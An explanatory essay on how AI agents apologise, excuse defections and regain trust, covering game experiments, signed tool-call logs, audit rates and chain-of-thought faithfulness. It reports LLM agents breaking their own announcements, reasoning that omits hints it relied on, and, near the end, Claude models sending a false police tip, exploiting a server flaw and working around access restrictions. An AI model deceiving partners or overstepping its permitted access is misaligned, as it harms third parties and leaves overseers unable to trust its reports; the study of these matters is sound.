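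An older model, GPT-4, seems to have been less forgiving. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected permanently after one bad round. In the experiment with payments, exploited GPT-5.5 agents defected in the next round in only 2 of 60 cases, compared with 28 for Claude, 39 for Gemini and 59 for Mistral. These counts include cases in which the offender paid.

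### Payments after a one-sided defection

Payments made a large difference for some models. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which one agent had exploited the other and could include a payment in its apology. All four models apologised in every trial.

| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after an apology without one |
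|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 | Only one such trial |
| Gemini | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 | None |

The comparison is clearest for Gemini, whose apologisers cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not they had paid. The victims cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In one trial without a payment, the apologiser said it couldn't take on extra points but promised to cooperate, and the victim defected although the apologiser kept its promise.

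Claude's results were in the opposite direction, though the difference could be due to chance. Claude agents that paid cooperated in only 5 of 14 trials, so a payment did not even predict the payer's own behaviour. With Mistral, the apologiser cooperated in 18 of 30 trials after paying, but the victim cooperated only once.

In models of apology payments, a payment must exceed what the offender gained by defecting. Compared with mutual cooperation, defecting gained the offender 2 points in the conventional and mild versions and 5 in the harsh one. The average payments of 3.5 to 5 points were enough to cancel the gain in the conventional and mild versions, but were less than the 8 points needed to compensate the victim fully.

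Gemini's agents paid an average of 5 points, the amount that leaves both agents with a penalty of 5, and one of them explained that it was sharing the penalty equally. GPT-5.5's average came close to an equal split, while Claude's and Mistral's left larger gaps. Perhaps the victims cooperated once the scores were level, much as some people seem to punish accidents to even out earnings. But the four models differ in many other ways, so this is only a possibility.

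Mistral was the only model that paid after mutual defection, giving an average of 2 points. If both copies paid similar amounts, the payments largely cancelled out. Both copies then cooperated in 8 of these 30 trials and both defected in 21.

Ufeoshi and colleagues did not assign apologies or payments at random, so they treat these results as associations. People might pay mainly those partners who already seem forgiving. This is less of a concern here, because repeated trials in the same condition started from the same instructions, and the agents decided whether to pay before they saw each other's messages. But agents that paid also wrote different messages from agents that didn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the words.

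The payments also had no real consequences, because the trial ended after the agents saw their adjusted scores and chose once more. Even so, the chance to pay may have encouraged apologies. When it had no earlier round to consider, Claude apologised for exploiting the other agent in 17 of 30 trials when it could not pay and in all 30 when it could.

### The same reason, different conduct

Agents that gave the same reason for apologising often behaved differently afterwards. In trials with an earlier round, some agents that had exploited a partner said they were apologising to repair trust. Both Claude agents then cooperated in about 74% of these cases, and both defected in 21%. Both Mistral agents cooperated in only 23%, and both defected in 49%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs often returned to mutual cooperation, but in many cases only the apologiser cooperated.

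The models differed just as clearly after mutual defection. When an agent gave repairing trust as its reason, nearly all GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs cooperated next, as did about 80% of Claude pairs. Mistral pairs cooperated in about 40% of cases and defected in another 40%. These results depend on both agents' choices, so some of the failures were due to the victim and not the apologiser. They also don't show whether a stated reason was the actual cause of a model's decision.

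Some of the messages suggest confusion about the game. In the experiment with payments, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which the other agent had exploited it, and encouraged both agents to next choose Option A, which was defection. It then chose Option A every time, while its partner cooperated in 21 trials. Claude also sometimes proposed Option A as a way to cooperate. In one trial, it transferred 2 points with this proposal, and both agents defected.

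An agent that defected may have meant to cooperate and confused the two options by accident. It could equally have been using the language of cooperation to gain an advantage. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell which from the messages, and a partner in the game would have the same difficulty.

### How to test claims of accident

Apart from any such confusion, the experiment had no accidental defections. The offender's instructions included the statement "You chose Option A", so it could not truthfully say something had gone wrong with its move. Its apologies therefore resemble those in Fischbacher and Utikal's treatment without a quiz, where the harm was clearly deliberate and apologies seemed to backfire.

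Each trial also contained only one real decision, even though the instructions described a repeated game, so cooperating could not improve an agent's score in later rounds. An agent that cared only about its score in that round would defect. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results do not show how, for example, a GPT-5.5 agent would respond to an apology from a Mistral agent.

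Researchers could test whether agents' claims of accident are true by having them play the noisy game from the Nottingham experiment, in which a computer reversed some of the players' moves. In some games, the agents would write their own messages. The computer would record every intended move, so researchers could count how often agents that defected on purpose claimed it was an accident.

In other games, the researchers would randomly choose what the victim receives after each defection: nothing, a claim that the defection was an accident, that claim with a payment, or proof of the intended move. Comparing the victims' next moves would show how well each signal restores cooperation. Pairing different models would show whether agents respond as cooperatively to signals from a different model as to those from a copy of themselves.

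Such an experiment would need only about 70 independent defections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of a first excuse in Nottingham's high treatment.

### Whether agents do what they announce

An excuse is worth less when agents often say one thing and do another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, placed nine models in one-shot versions of six games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, did so least often (29%), and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68%).

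When a model could benefit from breaking its announcement without harming the group, it did so 73% of the time. When it could benefit only at the group's expense, it broke the announcement 38% of the time. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. By its ratings, most of the nine models usually wrote little or nothing to acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

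This experiment probably overstates how readily the models break their own promises, because the researchers wrote the announcements and instructed each model to maximise its payout. People can also have a strong incentive to lie, yet those who defected deliberately at Nottingham told the truth about 60% of the time.

In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then chose its move. Agents could later see what the others had announced and done, and rate how much they trusted each other. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

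One of the games closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more units of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.2. Each diner therefore gains 3.8 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if all five order it, each earns 2, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in this game, and they had nearly always written in their private plans that they would. Claude agents broke all of theirs in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Llama agents broke 98%, but in the opposite direction from the others. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so everyone did well.

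Honesty varied as much between games as between models. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort. It broke 62% of its announcements in a game where one player had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. GPT-5.2 also broke announcements in the second game, but only 4.5% of those deviations appeared in its private plans. Most look like changes of mind, although a written plan may not show how a model reached its decision.

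The experiment also mixed agents from different models, which Ufeoshi and colleagues did not do. The table shows average earnings per round in the restaurant game when one agent from a different model announced first.

| Group | The single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

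The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the other agents announced that they would, but those agents ordered the expensive one. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. An agent that responds to announcements in this way could also be easily deceived by false excuses.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about 90% of their first announcements were false, because they promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, even though they never began to cooperate. High trust ratings between agents may therefore show only that their announcements are accurate.

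Statements about making peace may be especially unreliable. In Anwar and Georgalos' games, where players chatted before every round, they followed through on 98% of their statements that they would cooperate if the other player did, but on only 49% of 138 statements about forgiveness or repair.

### How people respond when an AI apologises

Most research on AI apologies measures whether people who rely on an AI's advice trust it again after it makes a mistake and apologises. The AI has nothing to gain from the mistake, so people mainly doubt its competence. When one agent apologises to another, the agent receiving the apology also has to consider the other's intentions.

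Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, asked 193 people to make 40 stock-market choices with an AI adviser. The adviser seemed either human-like or machine-like, and when it apologized, it blamed either itself or an outside cause. Trust recovered better when the human-like adviser blamed itself and when the machine-like adviser blamed an outside cause.

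*I believe AI can learn from the error* (2023) used a similar game with 150 people. It compared the view that an AI can improve with the view that its abilities are fixed. Trust fell less after the mistake when people thought the AI could improve, and also when the AI blamed an outside cause in its apology. Trust recovered most when people thought the AI's abilities were fixed and the AI blamed an outside cause.

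*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (Turel and Cui, 2026) compared AI advisers with human experts. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, participants in two experiments estimated people's weight or rated their attractiveness. The adviser gave some accurate advice, then made an obvious mistake. It then said nothing, apologised without explanation, blamed its own limitations or blamed an outside cause.

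Turel and Cui measured reliance by how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice. A score of 0 usually means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. When the adviser apologised for its mistake, reliance fell by an average of 0.45 for an AI and 0.34 for a human. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. In the weight task, blaming an outside cause worked better than blaming the AI's own limitations, and it helped an AI more than it helped a human expert.

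These results seem to contradict Kim and colleagues' experiment with the accountant, in which people accused of incompetence did better to accept the blame than to deny it. This may be because people expect an accountant to learn from a mistake but think of a machine's abilities as fixed. A faulty machine will probably make the same mistake again, but if unusual input caused the error, the next piece of advice may be fine.

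An outside cause is easy to invent, though. In Turel and Cui's experiments, the AI apologized by blaming, for example, a lack of similar images in the information it was fed, a claim users normally can't check. If faulty systems offer the same excuse, users who learn this have no reason to believe it. Turel and Cui suggest that misleading excuses may sometimes be acceptable, for example when a navigation aid needs to keep its user calm.

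Explanations have done fairly well in other experiments. According to TU Dortmund, Konopka and Wiesche found in an experiment with 261 people that apologies and explanations restored trust in a chatbot about equally, but explanations led more people to continue using it. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but preferred empathetic ones after a biased answer.

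Expressing regret also helps, but perhaps not enough on its own. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with a sad face after it failed. It regained 44% of lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. People felt better about how it communicated, but their confidence in its abilities recovered less.

### Apologies that change what the agent does

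An AI can tie its apology directly to a change in its behaviour. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent using a framework they call Act-Assess-Apologise. The agent acts, checks whether the user is upset, and apologises if its own recent action seems to be the cause. In the same step, it gives a higher priority to avoiding that harm.

The agent was a simulated robot that was meant to collect rubbish in a living room without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. The room's layout made it impossible to finish the job without doing one or the other. The robot had learned several ways of behaving in advance, and an apology could switch it from one to another. The simulated user became upset only when the robot caused a harm that this user cared about.

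In one layout, the robot usually began by running over the cat's tail. If the user cared only about the cat, the robot typically apologised once and then avoided the cat by moving the table. In the other layout, if the user cared only about the table, most starting settings led the robot to protect the table after apologising, but it usually no longer finished its job.

Harland and colleagues also tested a user who cared about both the table and the cat. In the first layout, the robot kept the table in place but never learned to avoid the cat. It ran over the cat's tail and apologised in all 800 test episodes. After the first apology in each run, the programmed message said that the robot couldn't do any better.

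## Signed logs as proof of an accident

When an AI adviser blames an outside cause for its mistake, users normally can't check the claim. A record made at the time could show whether it is true. AI agents act through tool calls, such as sending an order or searching a database, and a program outside the agent can record each call as it happens. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, showing players each other's intentions brought cooperation back to about its error-free level, so a record that came close to revealing intentions would be valuable. However, the agent's owner, who wants to be forgiven, usually keeps the record.

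### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes changes to old entries detectable, though it doesn't stop its owner from making them. It relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

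Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use both in a security system for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. Each time an agent reads from a database or writes to it, a monitor outside the AI model adds a log entry in four steps:

1. It records the agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time and the name of the tool.
2. It adds a hash of the tool's arguments, such as the text of an order, without storing the text itself.
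3. It adds the hash of the previous entry.
4. It signs the entry with the organisation's key.

If someone later alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Updating entry 6 to match changes its hash too, so the forger has to redo every later entry and every signature. In a short test, ATI's checking program caught changes to every recorded field, as well as a forged signature.

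Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, arranges the hashes as a tree, so that an owner can prove that one entry belongs to a long log without showing the others. The system hashes every entry, then keeps joining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair until one hash, the root, is left. In a log with four entries, the proof for entry 3 is the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Anyone who already has the root can recompute it from entry 3 and these two hashes, then check that the two roots match. For a log of 10,000 entries, such a proof needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, the proof for that entry failed.

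Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Zhang's program took about a millisecond to record an action and handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer. All of ATI's security checks for a request with one tool call took about 0.174 milliseconds, including 0.024 for the log entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower system, Aegis, which inspects each tool call before allowing it and then writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

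### A delivery that never arrived

Suppose Ada's firm supplies flour to Ben's bakery, and each business has an AI agent that handles the daily orders. Ada's agent must get the flour to the bakery by eight each morning, and it books a courier through the courier's online service. One morning, no flour arrives. Ben's agent has no other information, so it can't rule out that Ada sold the flour to somebody else for a better price. Ada's agent replies that the courier's booking service failed, and sends three log entries.

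| Entry | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 06:00:02 | Check stock | Enough flour |
| 42 | 06:00:05 | Send order to courier | Sent |
| 43 | 06:00:35 | Wait for confirmation | No reply after 30 seconds |

Ben's agent checks the signatures with the public key of Ada's firm and recomputes the hashes. It also asks for the text of the order and checks its hash against the one in entry 42. If everything matches, the order had the right quantity and address, and nobody has altered these entries without re-signing them. If Ada's firm keeps an honest log, Ben can conclude that her agent sent the order and that the service timed out.

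He could conclude this from some logs but not others. ATI stores the tool's name and a hash of its arguments but not the tool's reply, so its log would show the order but not the timeout. Zhang's system stores a hash of the output and a code for how the program ended, while Aegis stores the output itself. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log leaves out, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries the log contains.

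Another part of ATI provides evidence that bears more directly on intention. An agent's standing instructions come from a text called the system prompt, and Ada could make her agent defect by adding a line to it. Under ATI, her firm registers the approved model, tools and a hash of the prompt. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which Ben's system compares with the registered version. Nguyen and Husain tested a simpler form of this check in a simulated network, using five models as agents. Every attack with an altered prompt failed when the check was in place. Without it, only 27% failed, and in those cases it was because the model itself refused.

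An unchanged prompt doesn't prove good intentions. The report comes from Ada's computer, which she could set up to send false reports. The approved prompt might also have always included an instruction to skip deliveries when the price of flour is high. Ben could not learn this from a hash. He would have to read the prompt, and even that would not show whether the model followed it.

### What a valid log leaves open

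Ada's agent might have cancelled the order at 06:01, and her firm might have deleted the entry. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log breaks the chain, but in Nguyen and Husain's design nobody can detect deletions from the end, because nothing records how long the log should be. Neither ATI nor Zhang's system records actions that it blocks, so a blocked attempt to cancel the order would not appear in the log. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of how much of a run a log covers doesn't show whether a missing stage never happened or was never recorded. They suggest that marking the start and end of each stage may help.

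The signing key is a larger weakness. Anyone who holds it can write an entirely new history in which every hash and signature is valid, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. Zhang's log has the same problem if the owner fully controls the computer. Both papers suggest storing evidence with outsiders. If Ada's agent sends Ben the latest hash every hour, he will notice if she later rewrites or removes entries logged before that hash.

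That protects old entries but doesn't ensure that new ones are true. Zhang's system records what an agent reports having done without checking that it happened, so Ada's agent could make up a timeout and sign it immediately. A signed log kept by the courier could expose this. If that log also shows an outage at six o'clock, Ada could have invented the timeout only with the courier's help.

A true log can also show carelessness. Ada's agent waited 30 seconds, never tried again, and did not contact another courier in the two hours it had left. The firms could agree in advance that an outage excuses a missed delivery only if the agent made three attempts and then tried a second courier. A program can check the log against this rule if the log records every attempt.

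Arranged failures are harder to deal with, because every entry in the log can be true. If Ada knows that the booking service closes for maintenance at six on Tuesdays, her agent can send the order then. The more often deliberate defectors can arrange such a failure, the weaker the proof becomes. In the running example, the error rate is 1/8 and the partner intends to defect 10% of the time. The table shows what Ben should believe after seeing a valid log, assuming that 80% of accidents leave proof.

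| Deliberate defections with an arranged failure | Chance that the defection was an accident |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 |

In the last row, deliberate defections come with proof as often as accidents do, so Ben learns nothing from the proof. He could still count the failures. Over 100 deliveries, an honest agent with an error rate of 1/8 would have about 12 or 13 failures and rarely more than 19, so an agent that deliberately caused another 12 or 13 would stand out. But Ada and Ben can expect only ten rounds, in which an honest agent would have one or two failures and a dishonest one two or three, and that difference is too small to prove anything.

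### When silence looks like guilt

If Ada has a log that would clear her, she will show it, so Ben can learn something when she doesn't. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the consequences for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but may also say nothing.

Their argument applies, for example, when every agent's log shows how many times it tried to book a courier, from zero to three, with each number equally likely, and Ben thinks better of agents that tried more often. If nobody showed a log, he would assume the average of 1.5 attempts, so agents that made two or three would do better to show theirs. The silent agents would then have made an average of 0.5 attempts, so those that made one would also want to show it. Only agents that never tried would stay silent, so Ben can treat silence as an admission of not trying.

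This conclusion holds only if every agent has a log, Ben knows this, and showing the log has no downside for the agent. If some honest agents have no log, Ben can no longer be sure what silence means, but he still counts their silence against them.

In the running example, 11.25% of rounds contain an accidental defection and 8.75% a deliberate one. When 80% of accidents leave proof, honest agents have to stay silent after the other 20%, which is 2.25% of rounds. If deliberate defectors never have proof, the chance that a silent defector had an accident is

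0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0875) ≈ 0.20.

Without any logs, it was 0.56. An honest agent whose log is missing is therefore much worse off than if logs had never existed.

| Accidents that leave proof | Chance of an accident if the defector shows none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

The harm begins well before logs become universal. Once more than about 22% of accidents leave proof, a defection without proof is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. If Ben forgives only when an accident is more likely, then above that threshold he will retaliate against every defection by an agent without a record.

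Logs of this quality still seem to be rare. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection against tampering. They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. The scan didn't examine logs directly, but Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. As long as most agents lack such logs, an agent's failure to provide one reveals little about that agent.

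Ben should also consider why a log is missing. If Ada's software has never been able to keep one, he learns nothing new from her silence after a defection, and his estimate should stay at 0.56. If she could have kept a log and chose not to, he has reason to be suspicious, because a firm that planned to defect would make the same choice.

An honest agent without a log can still regain a partner's trust by cooperating. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a partner either always means to cooperate or always means to defect. A defection without proof lowers the chance that Ada is the cooperative type from 0.9 to 0.20. One cooperative move then raises it to 0.64, and a second raises it to 0.93. This works only if Ben keeps dealing with her long enough to see those moves.

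Some evidence may survive even if the log is lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes. Using only the final text, an investigator could attribute 82% to 87% of its tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The method can help show which of several agents wrote an order, but it can't show whether a booking service failed.

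### How often Ben needs to check

Checking every excuse takes time, mostly because someone has to compare the entries with the courier's records and decide whether the agent took enough care. Verifying the signatures is a smaller part of the work. Ben can save effort by accepting most claims of accident unchecked and choosing at random which ones to check.

Suppose that he checks each claim with probability a, that a check always exposes a lie, and that he never cooperates again with a liar he has caught. If Ada defects on purpose and blames an accident, she saves the cost of cooperating, c. With probability a, she loses all future cooperation, which is worth b − c in each later round. With a continuation probability of ω, those rounds are worth (b − c)ω/(1 − ω) in total. Lying doesn't pay if

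a × (b − c)ω/(1 − ω) > c, which means a > c(1 − ω)/((b − c)ω).

With b = 2, c = 1 and ω = 0.9, future rounds are worth 9 and Ben has to check more than one claim in nine. The same minimum applies to an agent that lies in every round until Ben catches it.

Noise barely changes the limit. Errors reduce what Ada can expect to gain by defecting on purpose, because some of her intended defections come out as cooperation, and some of her intended cooperation would have come out as defection anyway. But errors also reduce Ben's chance of catching her and the value of future cooperation, which almost cancels out the effect of her smaller gain. If errors reverse one move in eight and a caught liar earns nothing afterwards, Ben has to check about 10.9% of claims instead of 11.1%. An honest agent would have an accident in one round in eight, so if Ben checked one claim in nine, he would check that agent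 only about once every 72 rounds.

The share of claims Ben must check depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last. At ω = 0.99, checking 1% of claims is enough, while at ω = 0.5 he would have to check them all. With the payoffs and continuation probability of the Nottingham experiment, where most excuses were false, he would have to check 14% in the high treatment and 29% in the low treatment.

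The punishment matters just as much. In the next table, there is no noise and Ben goes back to cooperating after a fixed number of rounds.

| Rounds of cooperation a caught liar loses | Share of claims Ben must check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 17% |
| All | 11% |

Checks must also detect lies. If Ada can produce a convincing false log half of the time, Ben must check twice as often, which means checking 22% of claims. An arranged failure passes every check of this kind, so checking more often would not deter it.

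If Ben forgives agents that say they have no log, every liar will say so. But if he treats a missing log as a lie, he will sometimes punish an honest agent. When one accident in five leaves no log and Ben checks one claim in nine, an honest agent has a 1 in 360 chance of losing the relationship in each round, or about 3% over ten rounds. Ben could reduce this harm by letting an agent without a log pay him 2 instead. This would make up for his loss and leave a deliberate defector worse off than if it had cooperated.

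Ben must also be willing to carry out the checks. Once the checks have deterred all lying, each one only confirms an honest claim, so he is tempted to skip them. If Ada realises that he has stopped, she can start lying. The firms could solve this by having software choose claims at random and check them automatically. The software must choose after each claim is made, because an agent that knew which claims would go unchecked could lie in those.

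### Privacy, shared standards and care

A log that clears Ada of blame also contains information about her other business. Nguyen and Husain store only hashes of a tool's arguments, but they warn that the certificates and logs can still expose which organisations deal with each other and how often. Hashing also gives little protection to short, predictable data. Ben could hash every likely order quantity until he found a match, unless Ada's system had added random characters to the quantity before hashing it.

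Zhang's tree lets Ada prove a single entry while hiding the others, but this privacy makes omissions harder to detect. To show that her agent didn't cancel the order later, she would have to reveal everything in the log between 06:00 and 08:00, including any dealings with Ben's competitors. An independent auditor could read those entries for Ben for a fee.

Permanent records can also conflict with people's legal right to have data about them erased. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key on request, which makes the entries unreadable but leaves the hashes intact. The program doesn't do this yet.

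Storage is a smaller problem. Zhang expects a personal agent to take a few hundred to a few thousand actions a day. At 1,000 actions a day and a kilobyte per entry, a year's log would take about 365 megabytes. Keeping every document and web page the agent read would take far more. Zhang's program also slowed as the log grew. It needed 19 milliseconds to produce a proof from 10,000 entries, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. Zhang attributes the slowdown to a part of the program that could be improved.

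Some firms will have to keep logs anyway. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems and, as Zhang notes, requires firms to keep them for at least six months. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Getting firms to agree may be harder than any of the technology. Before Ben can use Ada's log, they have to exchange keys, decide which fields to record and settle what counts as an excuse. Nguyen and Husain tried their system with eight simulated organisations, but all eight ran in one program and shared one log. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that no organisation can impose controls on the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organisations. The controls then depend on shared rules and infrastructure.

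Reliable proof can also make agents less careful. In the running example, an accident that Ben forgives leaves Ada 1 unit better off, because she avoids the cost of cooperating, and Ben 2 units worse off. Suppose that a standby courier would cut Ada's accident rate from 1/8 to 1/20. This would prevent 0.075 accidents a round and raise the pair's joint payoff by 0.075. But Ada's payoff would fall by 0.075, even if the courier were free.

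A payment corrects this. If Ada proves the accident and also pays Ben 2, each accident costs her 1 unit overall, the same as it costs the pair. She then gains from hiring the standby courier whenever it costs less than 0.075 a round, which is also when hiring it benefits the pair. The payment also makes arranged failures unprofitable, since each would save her 1 but cost her 2. Ben can still use the proof to judge whether to expect more defections.

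### The false tip in Philadelphia

A log helps only if somebody reads it and tells the people affected. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about the case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

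The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. This prompted them to search the website's own records, where they found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases it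 found had minimal real-world impact.

Nothing altered the model's move between its choice and its execution, so a log could not prove these were accidents in the way it can prove a timeout. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A log would show that the model submitted the form. Anthropic would need the instructions it had given to show that it had not intended this, and they would not establish whether it had taken enough care.

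The police also could not rely on the argument that silence reveals guilt. Ben becomes suspicious when Ada shows no proof because he knows that the flour never came. The police did not know that an AI had sent the tip, so they had no reason to infer anything from Anthropic's silence. When the victim doesn't know about the harm, disclosure depends on the responsible party finding the record and choosing to report it.

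Finding the record can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Only in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, did it discover that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further cases as serious as these.

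Random checks would not have been enough here. Checking slightly more than one claim in nine can deter an agent from lying about a defection that its partner has noticed, but if only one transcript in nine were read, an unnoticed incident would have an 89% chance of staying hidden. Even a perfect record is less useful if it arrives late, because Ben decides whether to retaliate before the next delivery. If he and Ada deal every day, they can expect their relationship to last ten days, so proof that takes 81 days would almost certainly come too late.

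## Whether an AI agent's account of its reasons can be trusted

Ben can't tell, even from a complete and genuine log, why Ada's agent sent the order at six, when the courier's booking service was down. The agent may send orders at six every day, or it may have picked that time because another buyer had offered more for the flour.

To find out which, Ben can ask the agent for its reasons, test how it behaves in similar situations, or have someone examine the model's internal activity. Ada may try to mislead him at each step. The agent's account may be wrong even if she does nothing.

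### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit factors that changed the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's reasons. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it names the factors that influenced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

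| Source of the hinted answer | Switches | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. The reasoning was most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention a wish to be consistent.

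These rates depend heavily on the method. When Young used keyword matching first and a panel of three other models for the unclear cases, the overall figure rose to 82.6%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in Young's study, and Young thinks more explicit hints explain part of the gap. A model that is unsure of its answer might also switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge.

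Ben would normally see only the message that Ada's agent sends him, which reveals less than the agent's reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases, but never in its final answer. The search counted common words such as "source" and "consistent", which long reasoning may contain by chance, so the true gap between reasoning and answers could be smaller.

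Suppose Ada also gives Ben the reasoning, and it contains no sign of a deliberate defection. The table shows how much this should reassure him if, as in the running example, he starts with a 0.56 chance that the defection was an accident. It assumes that the reasoning behind a real accident always looks innocent.

| Deliberate defections that the reasoning reveals | Chance of an accident if the reasoning looks innocent |
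|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| 40%, close to the lowest rate for hints | 0.68 |
| 70%, close to the average | 0.81 |
| 90%, close to the highest | 0.93 |

Reasoning of even average faithfulness would be useful evidence, but these rates come from exam questions where nobody was trying to hide anything. Ada could delete incriminating lines before sharing the text. If her system sent Ben a hash of the reasoning as the agent wrote it, she could no longer edit it undetected, but she could still tell the agent beforehand not to write down its motive.

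### Testing an explanation by changing the facts

Ben can also treat an explanation as a prediction. If the agent says it gave up because no other courier was free, he can rerun the agent with a free courier and see whether it makes the booking.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests small open models' stated reasons for rejecting an option. When the stated reason is that the option's description lacks a certain detail, the researchers add the detail and ask again. In one case, adding that a film was its director's last changed the decision. The added detail was false, but that didn't matter because the test only concerned whether its absence had caused the rejection.

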